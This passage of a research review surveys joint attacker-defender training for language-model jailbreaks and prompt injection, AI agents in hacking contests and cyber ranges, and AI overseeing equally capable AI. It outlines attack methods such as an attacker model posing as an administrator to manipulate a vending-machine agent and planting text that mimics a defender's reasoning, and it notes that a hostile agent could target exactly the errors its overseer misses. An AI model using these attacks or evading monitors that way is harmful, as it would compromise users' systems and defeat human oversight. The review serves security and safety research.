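| Model size | Attacker's training | Against the original model | Against the other method's defender |
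|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Shared weights | 18% | 6% |
| 3 billion | Separate adapters | 35% | 17% |
| 7 billion | Shared weights | 9% | 6% |
| 7 billion | Separate adapters | 24% | 18% |

The results against the original model are the better evidence, because only the attacker differs. They suggest that sharing weights weakens attackers, at least in small models. It's less clear that sharing weights weakens defenders. On WildJailbreak, attacks against the 3-billion-parameter defender succeeded 88.5% of the time with shared weights and 72.1% with adapters. At 14 billion parameters, attacks succeeded slightly less often with shared weights (66.1%) than with adapters (70.6%). Larger networks may have more capacity to keep the roles separate, or small adapters may limit how much a large defender can learn.

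### Separate models that learn in turn

A developer can also avoid the conflict by training two complete models. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) and AdvGRPO, the method in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), both freeze one model while the other learns, then switch. *MAGIC* first trains the attacker on written examples of 20 ways to disguise a request, while AdvGRPO first has the attacker practise against a frozen target.

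All the defenders in the next table started as Qwen2.5-7B. XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a computer process, so a defender that answers a smaller share of them has more false refusals.

| Method | WildJailbreak success, before and after | XSTest requests answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4% → 48.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
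| Separate adapters | 89.7% → 75.6% | 91.2% → 88.4% |
| *MAGIC* | 70.1% → 19.8% | 94.0% → 94.5% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 85.9% → 31.7% | 95.6% → 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 85.9% → 21.2% | 95.6% → 93.6% |

Each row comes from the team behind the method, and the tests weren't identical, since the same model has different starting figures. Other teams also found more false refusals with Self-RedTeam, which answered 82.8% to 90.4% of XSTest requests in their tests, compared with 96.0% in its own paper. Even so, the two methods with separate models seem to make larger gains than Self-RedTeam without many more false refusals on XSTest. But with AdvGRPO's larger attacker, the share of requests answered fell from 99.2% to 88.8% on WildJailbreak's harmless requests, which are written to look harmful.

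*MAGIC* compares its learning attacker with one that stayed frozen after its initial training. The defender trained against the frozen attacker was harder to break (attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time on WildJailbreak), but it answered only 81.2% of the XSTest requests. The learning attacker therefore seems to have made the defender better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but not more resistant to attacks. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a learning attacker did make the defender more resistant, although they compared it with a fixed set of attacks, not a frozen attacker.

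*MAGIC*'s attacker improved early in training, but its progress slowed as the defender adapted. It learned to combine disguises it had only seen separately, such as role play and translation. The defender also became more resistant to attacks from outside the training, but AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated method, still succeeded 54.7% of the time, down from 75.0%.

The AdvGRPO results show that a benchmark can fail to measure much of a model's attack skill. In conversations of up to five turns, Qwen2.5-14B with attack instructions got GPT-4.1 to comply with about 60% of HarmBench requests. A version with its refusals removed succeeded on 55%, and one that Bullwinkel and colleagues had trained to attack succeeded on 91%. Panfilov and colleagues removed refusals from their attackers but didn't train them to attack, so the 31% success rate they reported for equally capable models may be well below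 what a trained attacker could achieve.

Training against a stronger attacker also seems to produce a stronger defender. If both sides start untrained, the early attacks are weak, so the defender easily learns to resist them and then has little left to learn from. When the attacker wasn't trained first, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the final defender 32.1% of the time on average, compared with 21.8% when it was. However, results varied so much between the three training runs that the size of the effect is uncertain.

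### More successes, worse answers

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) paired a 14-billion-parameter attacker with Llama 3.1 8B as the defender. It gave the attacker no examples of jailbreaks. The attacker's reward multiplied a score for how detailed and convincing the defender's answer was by a score for how well that answer served the original request, so the attacker got no reward for asking for something harmless. After each round of attack training, the defender learned to refuse the attacks that had worked.

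The attacker's success rate rose in every round, but the answers it obtained got worse. The harm score in this table is 0 for a refusal and up to 1 for a convincing, specific answer.

| Round | Attacks that avoided refusal | How convincing the answers were, from 1 to 5 | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 4.79 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 62% | 2.83 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 76% | 2.38 | 0.22 |

The attacker was winning on success rate but losing on harm, though its losses on harm came mostly in the second round. On one of the two test sets, its harm score barely changed between rounds two and three, falling from 0.311 to 0.306.

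The defender also improved against five kinds of attack that it hadn't trained on. The average harm score for these attacks fell from 0.479 to 0.272 after one round and 0.115 after three. But the first-round defender answered only 44.4% of 250 safe XSTest requests, and only 8% of those set in games or fiction. It answered all 100 ordinary requests from another collection, so that test didn't reveal the problem. Its score on a test of general conversation fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

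### OpenAI's GPT-Red

The largest published attempt at joint training is *GPT-Red*, from July 2026. OpenAI built it mainly to find prompt injections. The attacker practises on ordinary agent tasks such as searching the web, reading email or fixing code. Partway through each task, the system pauses the defender and lets the attacker edit one tool result or a few files. The attacker's goal might be to make the defender send private data to an outside address.

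Before submitting a final attack, the attacker can test drafts on the defender. The attacker sometimes sees everything the defender did in response, along with the probability the defender gave to each word. Automatic checks reject attacks that change things a real outsider couldn't reach. The attacker earns a reward if its final attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting and for finishing the user's task.

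OpenAI trained the attacker with roughly as much computing power as it used for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. It also mixed in ordinary training tasks to preserve the attacker's other abilities.

When the researchers used only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. With many defenders that had different strengths, it had to look for each one's weaknesses. The researchers checked this by training an early version of the attacker against nine frozen models, then testing whether attacks that worked on one model also worked on the other eight. Many didn't, so the attacker had evidently learned more than a single trick that worked on every model.

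GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 without this training is a good baseline. In scenarios from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers when it had to write a single attack. It did better when it could test drafts on the defender, and GPT-Red did better still. On ten other data-theft tasks, the two models made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Training specifically for attack can therefore make one model much better at attacking than another with the same origin and probably similar general capability.

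GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine in OpenAI's office that was run by an AI agent. After practising in a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. Verifying the sender's identity outside the model would have stopped that attack.

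OpenAI found in smaller experiments that training against a learning attacker made defenders more robust than training against a prompted one, even if the prompted attacker could test its drafts. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One attack GPT-Red found was to plant text that looks like the defender's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted this kind of attack 5.2% of the time and GPT-5.6 95.9%.

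The defence also carried over to attacks that GPT-5.6 hadn't seen in training. OpenAI had withheld the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, several sets of tasks, and all of agentic coding. Resistance on these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. The model also resisted every human-written attack that OpenAI reran from the earlier contest. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the contest's scenarios and could test its drafts, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded.

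In that last test, though, the defender, GPT-5.6, had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test. GPT-Red had also trained less on jailbreaks than on injections, and the UK AI Security Institute still broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards before launch.

### Narrow attackers and forgetful defenders

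An attacker rewarded only for success gains little from trying new methods once it finds one that works. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured how much this reduces the diversity of its attacks. After each training session, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Another model converted each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the paper measured diversity as the average distance between the lists for attacks on the same request.

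Over three runs, the diversity of attacks fell to between 61% and 63% of its starting level, while the share of requests on which the attacker's first try succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. The share of successful attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14% early in training to 63% by the end. Attacks also got longer, which affects the diversity measure, but among attacks of similar length diversity still fell to between 68% and 72% of its starting level.

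Tava trained every attacker against a learning defender, so the experiment can't show that joint training caused the narrowing. Other evidence suggests that joint training helps prevent narrowing. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% with Self-RedTeam's joint training. OpenAI also saw more narrowing with a fixed defender. But joint training isn't always enough, since AdvGRPO's attacker also became narrow.

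The defender can also forget. As the attacker moves on, old attacks disappear from training, and resistance to them can fade. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, measure forgetting by collecting the attacks that worked in an earlier round and calculating

F = average of (success rate now − success rate then).

A positive F means that these attacks now work better than before. But F can be zero even when the defender has lost everything it learned about an attack. For example, if an attack worked 80% of the time in round one, 5% in round three and 80% again in round six, comparing round six with round one gives zero.

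*DACE* addresses both problems. To keep the attacker varied, it divides attacks into 120 types, one for each combination of 12 subjects and 10 styles, and gives the attacker a bonus for using types that have been rare so far. The attacker has to label each attack with its type, so rewording an old attack shouldn't earn the bonus if the attacker labels honestly.

To help the defender remember, *DACE* stores successful attacks and mixes some of them into later training. It estimates the chance that a stored attack still works as

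(1 + s) / (2 + s + f),

where s and f count its recent successes and failures. An attack with one of each and an attack with ten of each both get an estimate of 50%, but the first is much less certain. *DACE* draws a random value from the plausible range for each attack and replays those with the highest values, so it retests uncertain attacks as well as dangerous ones. The counts shrink every round because old results say less about the current defender. Yu and colleagues report better resistance to unfamiliar attacks with no loss of general ability.

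### What happened with Go

The board game Go provides an older and cleaner test of joint training. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mainly by playing against itself, and it plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program only to beat it. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though it lost to human amateurs.

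The attacker's main trick was to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones that KataGo wrongly treated as safe, then capture the ring. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. KataGo had trained against an opponent as strong as itself, but that opponent had the same weakness and so never exploited it. La Malfa and colleagues see the same danger in language models that share weights.

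KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defense and two others: alternating between training new attackers and training KataGo to beat them, and building a Go program on a different kind of neural network. Some of the defenses worked well against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three systems. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring trick.

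Go should be an easy case for the defender. The rules are fixed, a program can generate unlimited practice games, and the winner is always clear. A language model has to defend against a much wider range of attacks, and the judge of whether an attack succeeded is often unreliable.

### Whether the balance moves towards defence

Joint training also helps a defender resist attacks that the training did not find. Markasserithodi and colleagues trained a second defender in the same way, but on attacks from PAIR, a program that rewrites a request after each refusal. Its harm scores fell by 72% to 87% on PAIR attacks, but the average across all five kinds of attack fell by only 28.6%. That average fell by 43.2% after one round of training with the attacker that had found its own methods. GPT-5.6's results on human attacks and withheld tasks are consistent with this.

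The defenders' training still leaves clear gaps when carried over to other attacks. The *CHASE* defender got worse at resisting translated requests on one test set, and handwritten role-play jailbreaks still worked 27.8% of the time. Against *MAGIC*'s defender, an attacker that could try ten strategies over several turns eventually succeeded on 85.4% of requests, down from 94.9%.

Overall, joint training has made current models harder to attack, and in that sense has moved the level towards defence, but nobody has shown that it changes the slope. To test this, researchers would need to freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it, as Tseng and colleagues did in Go, and also record how much computing the attacker needs. Repeating this for defenders with different amounts of joint training would give a slope like the one Howe and colleagues measured, where anything above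 1 favours the defender. Results in Go suggest that the slope could be well below 1.

In practice, the two sides' budgets and access are rarely equal. A developer with a closed model can give its own attacker access to the defender's full behaviour and word probabilities, and can run millions of trials without the attacker being banned. An outsider can train an attacker with the same freedom only if the developer publishes the weights.

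## The same models attacking and defending computer networks

It is easier to judge whether an attack succeeded in contests on computer networks than in jailbreak research, because software can check whether the attacker got control of a machine. The defender's policy is also simple to state: keep outsiders out while letting legitimate users use the network.

### Two teams with identical machines

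In an attack/defense contest, two teams receive identical copies of a machine with security flaws. Each team tries to break into the other's copy while protecting its own. An attacker can prove it got in by reading a flag, a secret piece of text stored on the machine, so hackers call these contests "capture the flag".

The format makes a well-controlled test because both teams face the same flaws for the same length of time. If every agent also runs on the same model, a difference in capability can't explain the result. But the roles aren't perfectly symmetrical, since a defender logs in to its own machine as the administrator, while an attacker starts with only the other machine's network address.

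In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran 23 of these contests with Claude Sonnet 4 in every role. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, and each contest lasted 15 minutes. A team could earn up to 300 points for flags and up to 200 for keeping its own services running.

Attackers broke into 13 of the 46 machines (28.3%). Defenders patched at least one flaw on 25 (54.3%), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.019). But patching one flaw doesn't keep an attacker out if there are others, and a careless patch can take down the service it was meant to protect. The table shows how the defenders' success rate changes with the definition of success. The first two rows come from counting the match-by-match results, and the other three are the researchers' own measures.

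| What counts as a successful defence | Defenders who achieved it |
|---|---|
| Nobody broke in | 71.7% |
| Nobody broke in and services stayed up | 39.1% |
| The defender patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| It patched a flaw and services stayed up | 23.9% |
| It patched a flaw, services stayed up and nobody broke in | 15.2% |

The attackers' figure is 28.3% under every definition, so the defenders are 43 percentage points ahead by the first and 13 behind by the last. The second row is probably the most useful for a shop, which wants its website working and intruders kept out and doesn't much care how many patches that took. By this measure the defenders are somewhat ahead, but some of them were lucky to face an attacker that made no progress.

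Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference between the attackers' success rate and the defenders' by either of the two strictest measures of defense, and they describe this as near-parity. That is a generous reading of only 46 results, because the attackers' lead over defenders by the strictest measure could plausibly be anything from −4 to +30 percentage points.

Apart from the 13 break-ins and 7 complete defences, both sides failed on 26 machines. The contest platform didn't list each machine's flaws, so the researchers couldn't always tell whether a good defence had stopped an attack or the attacker had missed the way in.

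Twelve of the 23 matches were draws. In ten of the other eleven, the points for keeping services running decided the winner. Defending agents often changed settings that were already fine, such as those for remote login, and lost points when something stopped working. The 15-minute limit probably helped defenders overall, since it left little time for attacks with several stages. Only one attacker gained full control of a machine.

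Alias Robotics led the study and makes the agent software used in the contests, and the paper ends with a call for defenders to adopt that software. The company had an interest in finding that AI defenders can keep up, although the researchers did report results under strict scoring criteria, which made the defenders look worse. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, so the contests weren't fully autonomous. Nobody can repeat the contests on the same platform because its owner closed it in June 2025.

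### Giving advice to one side

A similar format can test whether an improvement helps attackers or defenders more. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, January 2026) tested automated strategic advice this way.

To produce the advice, a language model first reads the agent's own log and maps the possible routes through the target, with each step of an attack as a point on the map. A program then treats the map as a game in which the attacker picks a route and the defender picks points to inspect, and calculates the best random mix of choices for each side. In one of the researchers' examples, the defender should make about 67% of its inspections at one point and 33% at another, which limits the attacker's chance of success to 3.5%. A language model then turns the result into written advice and adds it to the agent's instructions. The system updates the advice after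 roughly every 80 tool uses.

The researchers gave this advice to a team's attacker, its defender or both, and matched each team against one without advice. All the agents ran on the same model. The table shows wins and losses in two easy games. The other matches were draws.

| Who on the team got advice | First game, won–lost | Second game, won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | 33.3%–42.9% | 19.0%–23.8% |
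| Defender only | 57.1%–28.6% | 25.0%–15.0% |
| Both, separately | 52.9%–23.5% | 13.6%–31.8% |
| Both, with one shared map | 38.1%–33.3% | 52.4%–28.6% |

Advice seems to have helped the defender but not the attacker. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggest that an advised attacker kept following the recommended route after its opponent had closed it. This is plausible because the same kind of advice seemed to help against an undefended target, where attackers succeeded in 6 of 14 runs with advice and 2 of 15 without it.

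All of these samples are small. The paper reports 25 matches for each pairing, but its percentages are only consistent with totals between 17 and 22. The defender's best result, 57.1% to 28.6%, corresponds to about 12 wins and 6 losses. Two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

The result least likely to be luck came from a match between the two kinds of fully advised team. The team with one shared map beat the team with separate maps by 55% to 15% in the first game and 42.9% to 14.3% in the second. However, the attacker and defender on the shared-map team also shared their working notes. Sharing notes without any game theory might have worked just as well, but the researchers didn't test that.

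Alias Robotics made the advice system, the agent software and the model, so an independent repeat with more matches would be valuable.

### Whole networks with a live defender

An attacker in a company network usually has to move from one machine to the next, which a contest with one machine per side can't test. Security teams practise on simulated networks called cyber ranges, but most of these are static, meaning no defender responds to the attack.

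*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, April 2026) added defending agents to cyber ranges. The attacker, running on Claude Opus 4.6, achieved 41% to 100% of its goals on static ranges, depending on the range. Defenders cut this to between 0% and 55%. Detailed results from two of the networks, where the defenders also ran on Opus 4.6, show where the low figures come from.

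| Defending agents | Flags lost, 6-machine network | Flags lost, 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One, protecting a single machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One with control of every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The second row is outside the headline range, since taking 18 to 21 of 30 flags is a success rate of 60% to 70%. Protecting one machine did little because the attacker exploited an identical flaw on a neighbouring one instead.

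The test counted only flags, and by that measure defence won completely in the last two rows. One agent with control of the whole network did as well as 30 separate agents, at a cost of $1.31 instead of $63. But on the 30-machine network, the defenders won by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable. The test had no penalty for shutting out legitimate users. Under the rules of the 15-minute contests, the defenders would have lost most of their points for availability.

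The researchers also ran two larger exercises, in which the defender had a 30-minute head start, a plan of the network and every administrator password. In the first, which simulated a company, the attacker captured 11 machines in about four hours without a defender and 6 machines in 12 hours with one. This is probably where the 55% comes from. Even with a defender present, the attacker gained control of the company's central system of user accounts. The defender had changed the staff passwords but left the default passwords on the security monitoring system, and the attacker found one of the new passwords in the monitoring logs.

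The second exercise simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later, without losing any machines. This is slightly less impressive because the defended run lasted less than seven hours. Without a defender, the attacker had needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take everything, and had captured only 3 machines in a first session of about four hours.

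A repeat with a smaller defending model, alias2-mini, shows that the outcome of a single exercise can be misleading. The small model also lost no machines in the second exercise, but it had put its firewall rules on its own computer instead of the ones under attack. Most of the protection came from strong passwords that were there from the start. In the company exercise, the small model detected the attacker much sooner than Opus had, then locked itself out of its own computer. The attacker captured 11 machines, the same number as with no defender.

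On the 6-machine and 30-machine networks, the small model defended as well as Opus under every strategy, to within one flag. As an attacker, it captured none of the 164 flags in that set of ranges, while Opus captured 67. This suggests that basic hardening takes less skill than attacking. However, blocking nearly all traffic takes very little skill, and the result might have been different if the test had required the servers to stay up.

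Alias Robotics makes alias2-mini, and its partner in the study, CYBER RANGES, sells cyber exercises. The companies therefore benefit from the paper's conclusions that small private models can be competent defenders and that static ranges are becoming too easy. The evidence for the second conclusion is much stronger.

### One attacker or a team

The same researchers compared a single attacking agent with groups of agents on a 15-machine training network with 27 flags. Each run lasted about eight hours. Opus 4.6 captured 14 flags alone and also 14 when it could create helpers that worked separately. A team whose members could message one another captured 19, but it had looked up published solutions on the internet, and the researchers could verify only 14 of its flags as real break-ins.

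Adding agents therefore brought no proven gain here, whereas using a planning team did help in the attack on the simulated airline. The choice of model mattered much more. The older Opus 4.5 never captured more than 8 flags, though technical failures ended most of its runs early. Each step in a network attack usually depends on the one before, so the work may be harder to divide among agents than a collection of separate puzzles.

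### What more computing buys

An attacker can also let one agent work for longer. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens T that the agent may use:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(T).

Here a and b are constants for a given model and set of tasks, so every doubling of the token budget adds the same number of percentage points. The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two figures, and each doubling adds about 5.4 points. Adding another 25 points would mean multiplying the budget by 25 again, to 1.25 billion tokens.

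These diminishing returns offer little reassurance because extra tokens are cheap. Attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so 25 times as many tokens would cost about $250. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have judged those tasks safe.

Newer models also make better use of a large budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern across several fields, with tests that included 71 hacking puzzles and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. An upgrade can therefore raise b as well as a, and a test with a small budget will miss part of the improvement. Performance on the 32-step attack was probably still rising at 100 million tokens, according to the AI Security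 Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

The institute has since had to build harder ranges. On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. This network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

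OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking were off for these tests, and a setup error gave the newest model a head start. More importantly, no security team was watching. The earlier ranges had no active defenders either, and AISI notes that they didn't penalise attackers for setting off alarms.

The token curves leave out the risk of being detected in a defended network. If a defender has a 10% chance of noticing an intruder in any given hour, a five-hour attack has a 59% chance of going unnoticed, and a 20-hour attack has only a 12% chance. Extra computing makes each further step more likely to succeed, but an attacker that uses it to spend more hours inside the network is also more likely to get caught. Researchers would need to measure the token curve again with a defender present to find out which effect is larger.

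### A dollar of attack and a dollar of defence

Defenders can also buy more computing, but it may help them less than it helps attackers. In July 2026, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer) compared attack and defence tasks. The attack tasks were hacking puzzles. In the defence tasks, the model searched the records of a past attack and answered the kind of questions an investigator might ask.

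The researchers set a limit of $2.10 per task. They then rescored the finished runs, counting any success that cost more than $0.80 as a failure. This shows what the same model gained on the same task from the extra $1.30. The defence scores are shares of the available points.

| Model | Attack, $0.80 → $2.10 | Defence, $0.80 → $2.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 91.3% → 93.9% |
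| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% | 73.0% → 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 74.1% → 81.0% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that spending more helps attackers more reliably than defenders. Opus and DeepSeek fit this conclusion, but GPT-5.5 gained more on defence. The starting scores explain much of the difference, because Opus had less than nine points left to gain on defence and GPT-5.5 had about the same left on attack.

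DeepSeek is the fairest comparison because its starting scores on attack and defence were similar. The extra money raised its attack score by ten points but didn't raise its defence score. Another defence run with a $4.20 limit scored only 0.9 points higher. DeepSeek kept searching the records, but apparently after it had missed the important clue. Some of its runs also reached a limit on the number of messages, which may have lowered the score.

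Two other problems make the scores hard to compare. The defence questions have been public for years, and GPT-5.5 got 54.9% of the points without looking at any records, so it may have seen the answers in training. Refusals also distorted the attack scores. Claude Fable 5 refused every puzzle. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4% at first and 87.2% after OpenAI verified the researchers' account, though other things may have changed between the two runs.

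The tasks also don't directly oppose each other, because investigating a past attack doesn't stop it. The comparison is therefore some evidence of how much extra computing helps in two kinds of security work, but it can't show how often an attacker would succeed if both sides of one contest doubled their computing budgets.

### Why attack is easier to train

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and attacks are easy to score. If the agent submits the right flag, it has broken in. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) lists how existing benchmarks score the stages of an attack, and for several stages they can run the attack and check the result. A developer can repeat this millions of times without a human judge.

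Developers can also train agents on successful attacks. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) describes how researchers created artificial records of long attacks, because real ones are scarce, and trained agents on them. The agents then did better on several sets of hacking puzzles.

One successful break-in is enough to prove that an attack works. A defence is harder to score because it also has to stop attacks that nobody has tried yet, so failed break-ins can't prove that it works. If 300 independent attacks all fail, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attacks, all of which must fail. Even then, the limit applies only to attackers like the ones in the test.

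The score also has to include everything the defender might break, since such damage is the network equivalent of a chatbot's false refusals. If a developer rewarded a defending agent only for the flags it protected, the agent could learn to cut off every server, as the defenders did on the 30-machine network. Adding points for working services helps, but someone has to write the checks, and the agent may damage something they don't cover.

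Some defensive work is easy to score. A program can check a patch for a known flaw by replaying the attack, then run the ordinary tests to confirm that the software still works. The pharmacy website in *RvB* improved quickly with this kind of feedback. So training should help defenders most with finding and patching specific flaws, and least with noticing a quiet intruder or deciding whether to shut down a hospital's network on a suspicion.

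Defenders can also use a good attacking model to test their own systems. When AISI tried this in its own computing environment, a frontier model found a five-step attack that could have given an ordinary user access to other users' work and data. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

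After a defender finds a flaw, someone has to confirm that it's real, report it to whoever maintains the software, and write and test a patch. The maintainer then releases the patch, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. An attacker needs only one working attack and one machine that still has the flaw.

Publishing a patch can even help attackers for a while, because they can compare the old and new versions of the software to see what changed. The dangerous period for an organisation then lasts from the day attackers have a working attack until the day it installs the patch:

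days exposed = days to install the patch − days to build the attack.

Suppose an organisation takes 45 days to install a patch, of which 5 are technical work and 40 are spent waiting for approvals and a night when it can switch the system off. If attackers take 30 days to work out the flaw, the organisation is exposed for 15 days. If both sides then get the same model, which does technical work ten times faster, the attackers need only 3 days. The organisation still needs 40.5 days because waiting takes as long as before, so its exposure grows from 15 days to 37.5.

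These figures are invented, but long delays are common in practice. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge evidence of slow patching in hospitals, where a failed update can do serious harm. Their contests did not include such delays, because a defending agent could change its own machine immediately, without approval.

The delay is a reason to offer a new model to defenders first. But their head start may be short. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability between open models and the best closed ones had shrunk from the six to ten months it measured in 2025. That finding covers only models released before the large jump in hacking ability in spring 2026, so the gap may have widened again. A head start of a few months won't be enough for an organisation that takes a year to replace old equipment.

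### Lasting advantage or difficult transition

Some researchers expect AI to give attackers a lasting advantage. Balassone and colleagues summarise the case for this view fairly, though they disagree with it. The defender has to deal with every flaw because an attacker needs only one. Fixing flaws also costs more and takes longer than exploiting them. An attacker can rerun a model that fails nine times out of ten, but a company can't install patches with that failure rate.

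The strongest evidence for this view comes from tests on networks that nobody was defending. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-secured network for about $50 in its fastest run, only months after the best models could barely break into a weakly secured one. Many small organisations have nobody watching their networks at night, so a test without a defender may be fairly realistic for them. In the company exercise, Opus 4.6 played both sides. The defender had a head start and every administrator password, but it still lost because it left two factory passwords unchanged.

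The other view is that attackers will gain for a while and defenders will gain in the end. It rests on the fact that a well-patched flaw stays patched, which is also why Garfinkel and Dafoe's model favours defence once both sides search hard enough. Suppose a company's software gains ten serious flaws a month, and the company finds and fixes 5% of its existing flaws each month. The number of flaws will settle where fixes balance additions:

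10 / 0.05 = 200.

If a better model lets the company fix 50% a month, the number of flaws settles at 20 instead, and most of the drop happens within a few months. But attackers have the same model, so during those months they can search through the 200 old flaws faster. The length of this difficult transition depends mainly on how quickly organisations install fixes.

The best evidence for this view is that defenders can already find serious flaws in their own systems cheaply, as AISI did. A defender also has the source code, the passwords and the right to rebuild the system. On the simulated networks, one agent with control of every machine stopped attacks that an agent on a single machine couldn't, but the servers didn't stay up, which makes the result weaker evidence.

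The number of flaws may not fall that far, because AI also writes software. If the company in the example used AI to write five times as much code with the same number of flaws per line, it would gain 50 flaws a month, and the total would settle at 100 instead of 20. If it wrote ten times as much code, the total would return to the original 200. Equipment that nobody can update would keep its flaws. Patches also don't prevent the use of stolen or reused passwords, which gave the attacker almost all of its progress in the two large exercises.

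The defenders' view is well supported for large companies that write their own software and can update it within days. It is weakly supported for hospitals, small firms and others that depend on old equipment, and attackers can choose their targets. A better test of the balance would put the same model on both sides of a large network, vary both budgets, and deduct points when legitimate users lose access. AISI has said it is adding active defences to its ranges, which would make part of this test possible.

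## AI systems overseeing AI systems of equal capability

An overseer is a model that checks another model's work or conduct. Unlike a network defender, which guards against hostile outsiders, it watches a system that its own organisation runs. In a shop that uses a customer-service model, for example, a second copy of the model might review every refund before it is paid. The second copy would look for refunds that customers got by lying, refunds the first copy approved by mistake, and possibly refunds the first copy approved because it was working against the shop.

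### How oversight differs from guarding a policy

The overseer reads text that another model wrote, and that text may mislead it. False alarms are also a problem, especially when misconduct is rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the overseer catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 101 actions in every 10,000, and on average fewer than one of them will be harmful.

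In other ways, the overseer is better placed than a chatbot dealing with a stranger. It may see the files the agent opened, the tools it used and sometimes its reasoning. It can also hold a payment, ask for evidence or stop the work. An owner who catches a model cheating can remove all its access, so the model may not get many more tries, unlike a customer who can open another account when their story fails. But a model that handles a million refunds has many opportunities to cheat. Access to the agent's reasoning may also be less useful than it was, since the UK AI Security Institute has reported that frontier models are getting harder to monitor.

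The biggest difference between oversight and a contest between attacker and defender is that the overseen agent may not be hostile. If the agent wrongly approves 1% of payment requests by accident, and the overseer misses 5% of those errors, then 0.05% of requests end in a bad payment. Accidents don't cluster where the overseer is weakest, so a low average miss rate is enough to guard against them. But a hostile agent that knew which errors the overseer misses could make only those, raising the miss rate from 5% to 100%.

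A developer that isn't sure of an agent's goals has the same reason to doubt a copy of that agent used as the overseer. The shop in the refund dispute didn't have this problem, because it could assume that its own model was at least trying to follow the policy. Most experiments avoid the problem by instructing one model to misbehave and another to guard against it, so they test the overseer's ability while assuming that it is trying to do the job.

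### Two ratings for each model

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success at oversight changes with the capability of each side. They had models play four games against one another, each model taking both the overseer's role and the opponent's. They then gave every model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. Elo is the rating system used in chess. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

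p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Under the Elo formula, an overseer with the same rating as the system it oversees wins 50% of the time. If the overseer is rated 100 points higher, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or 64%. A 200-point lead gives 76%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%.

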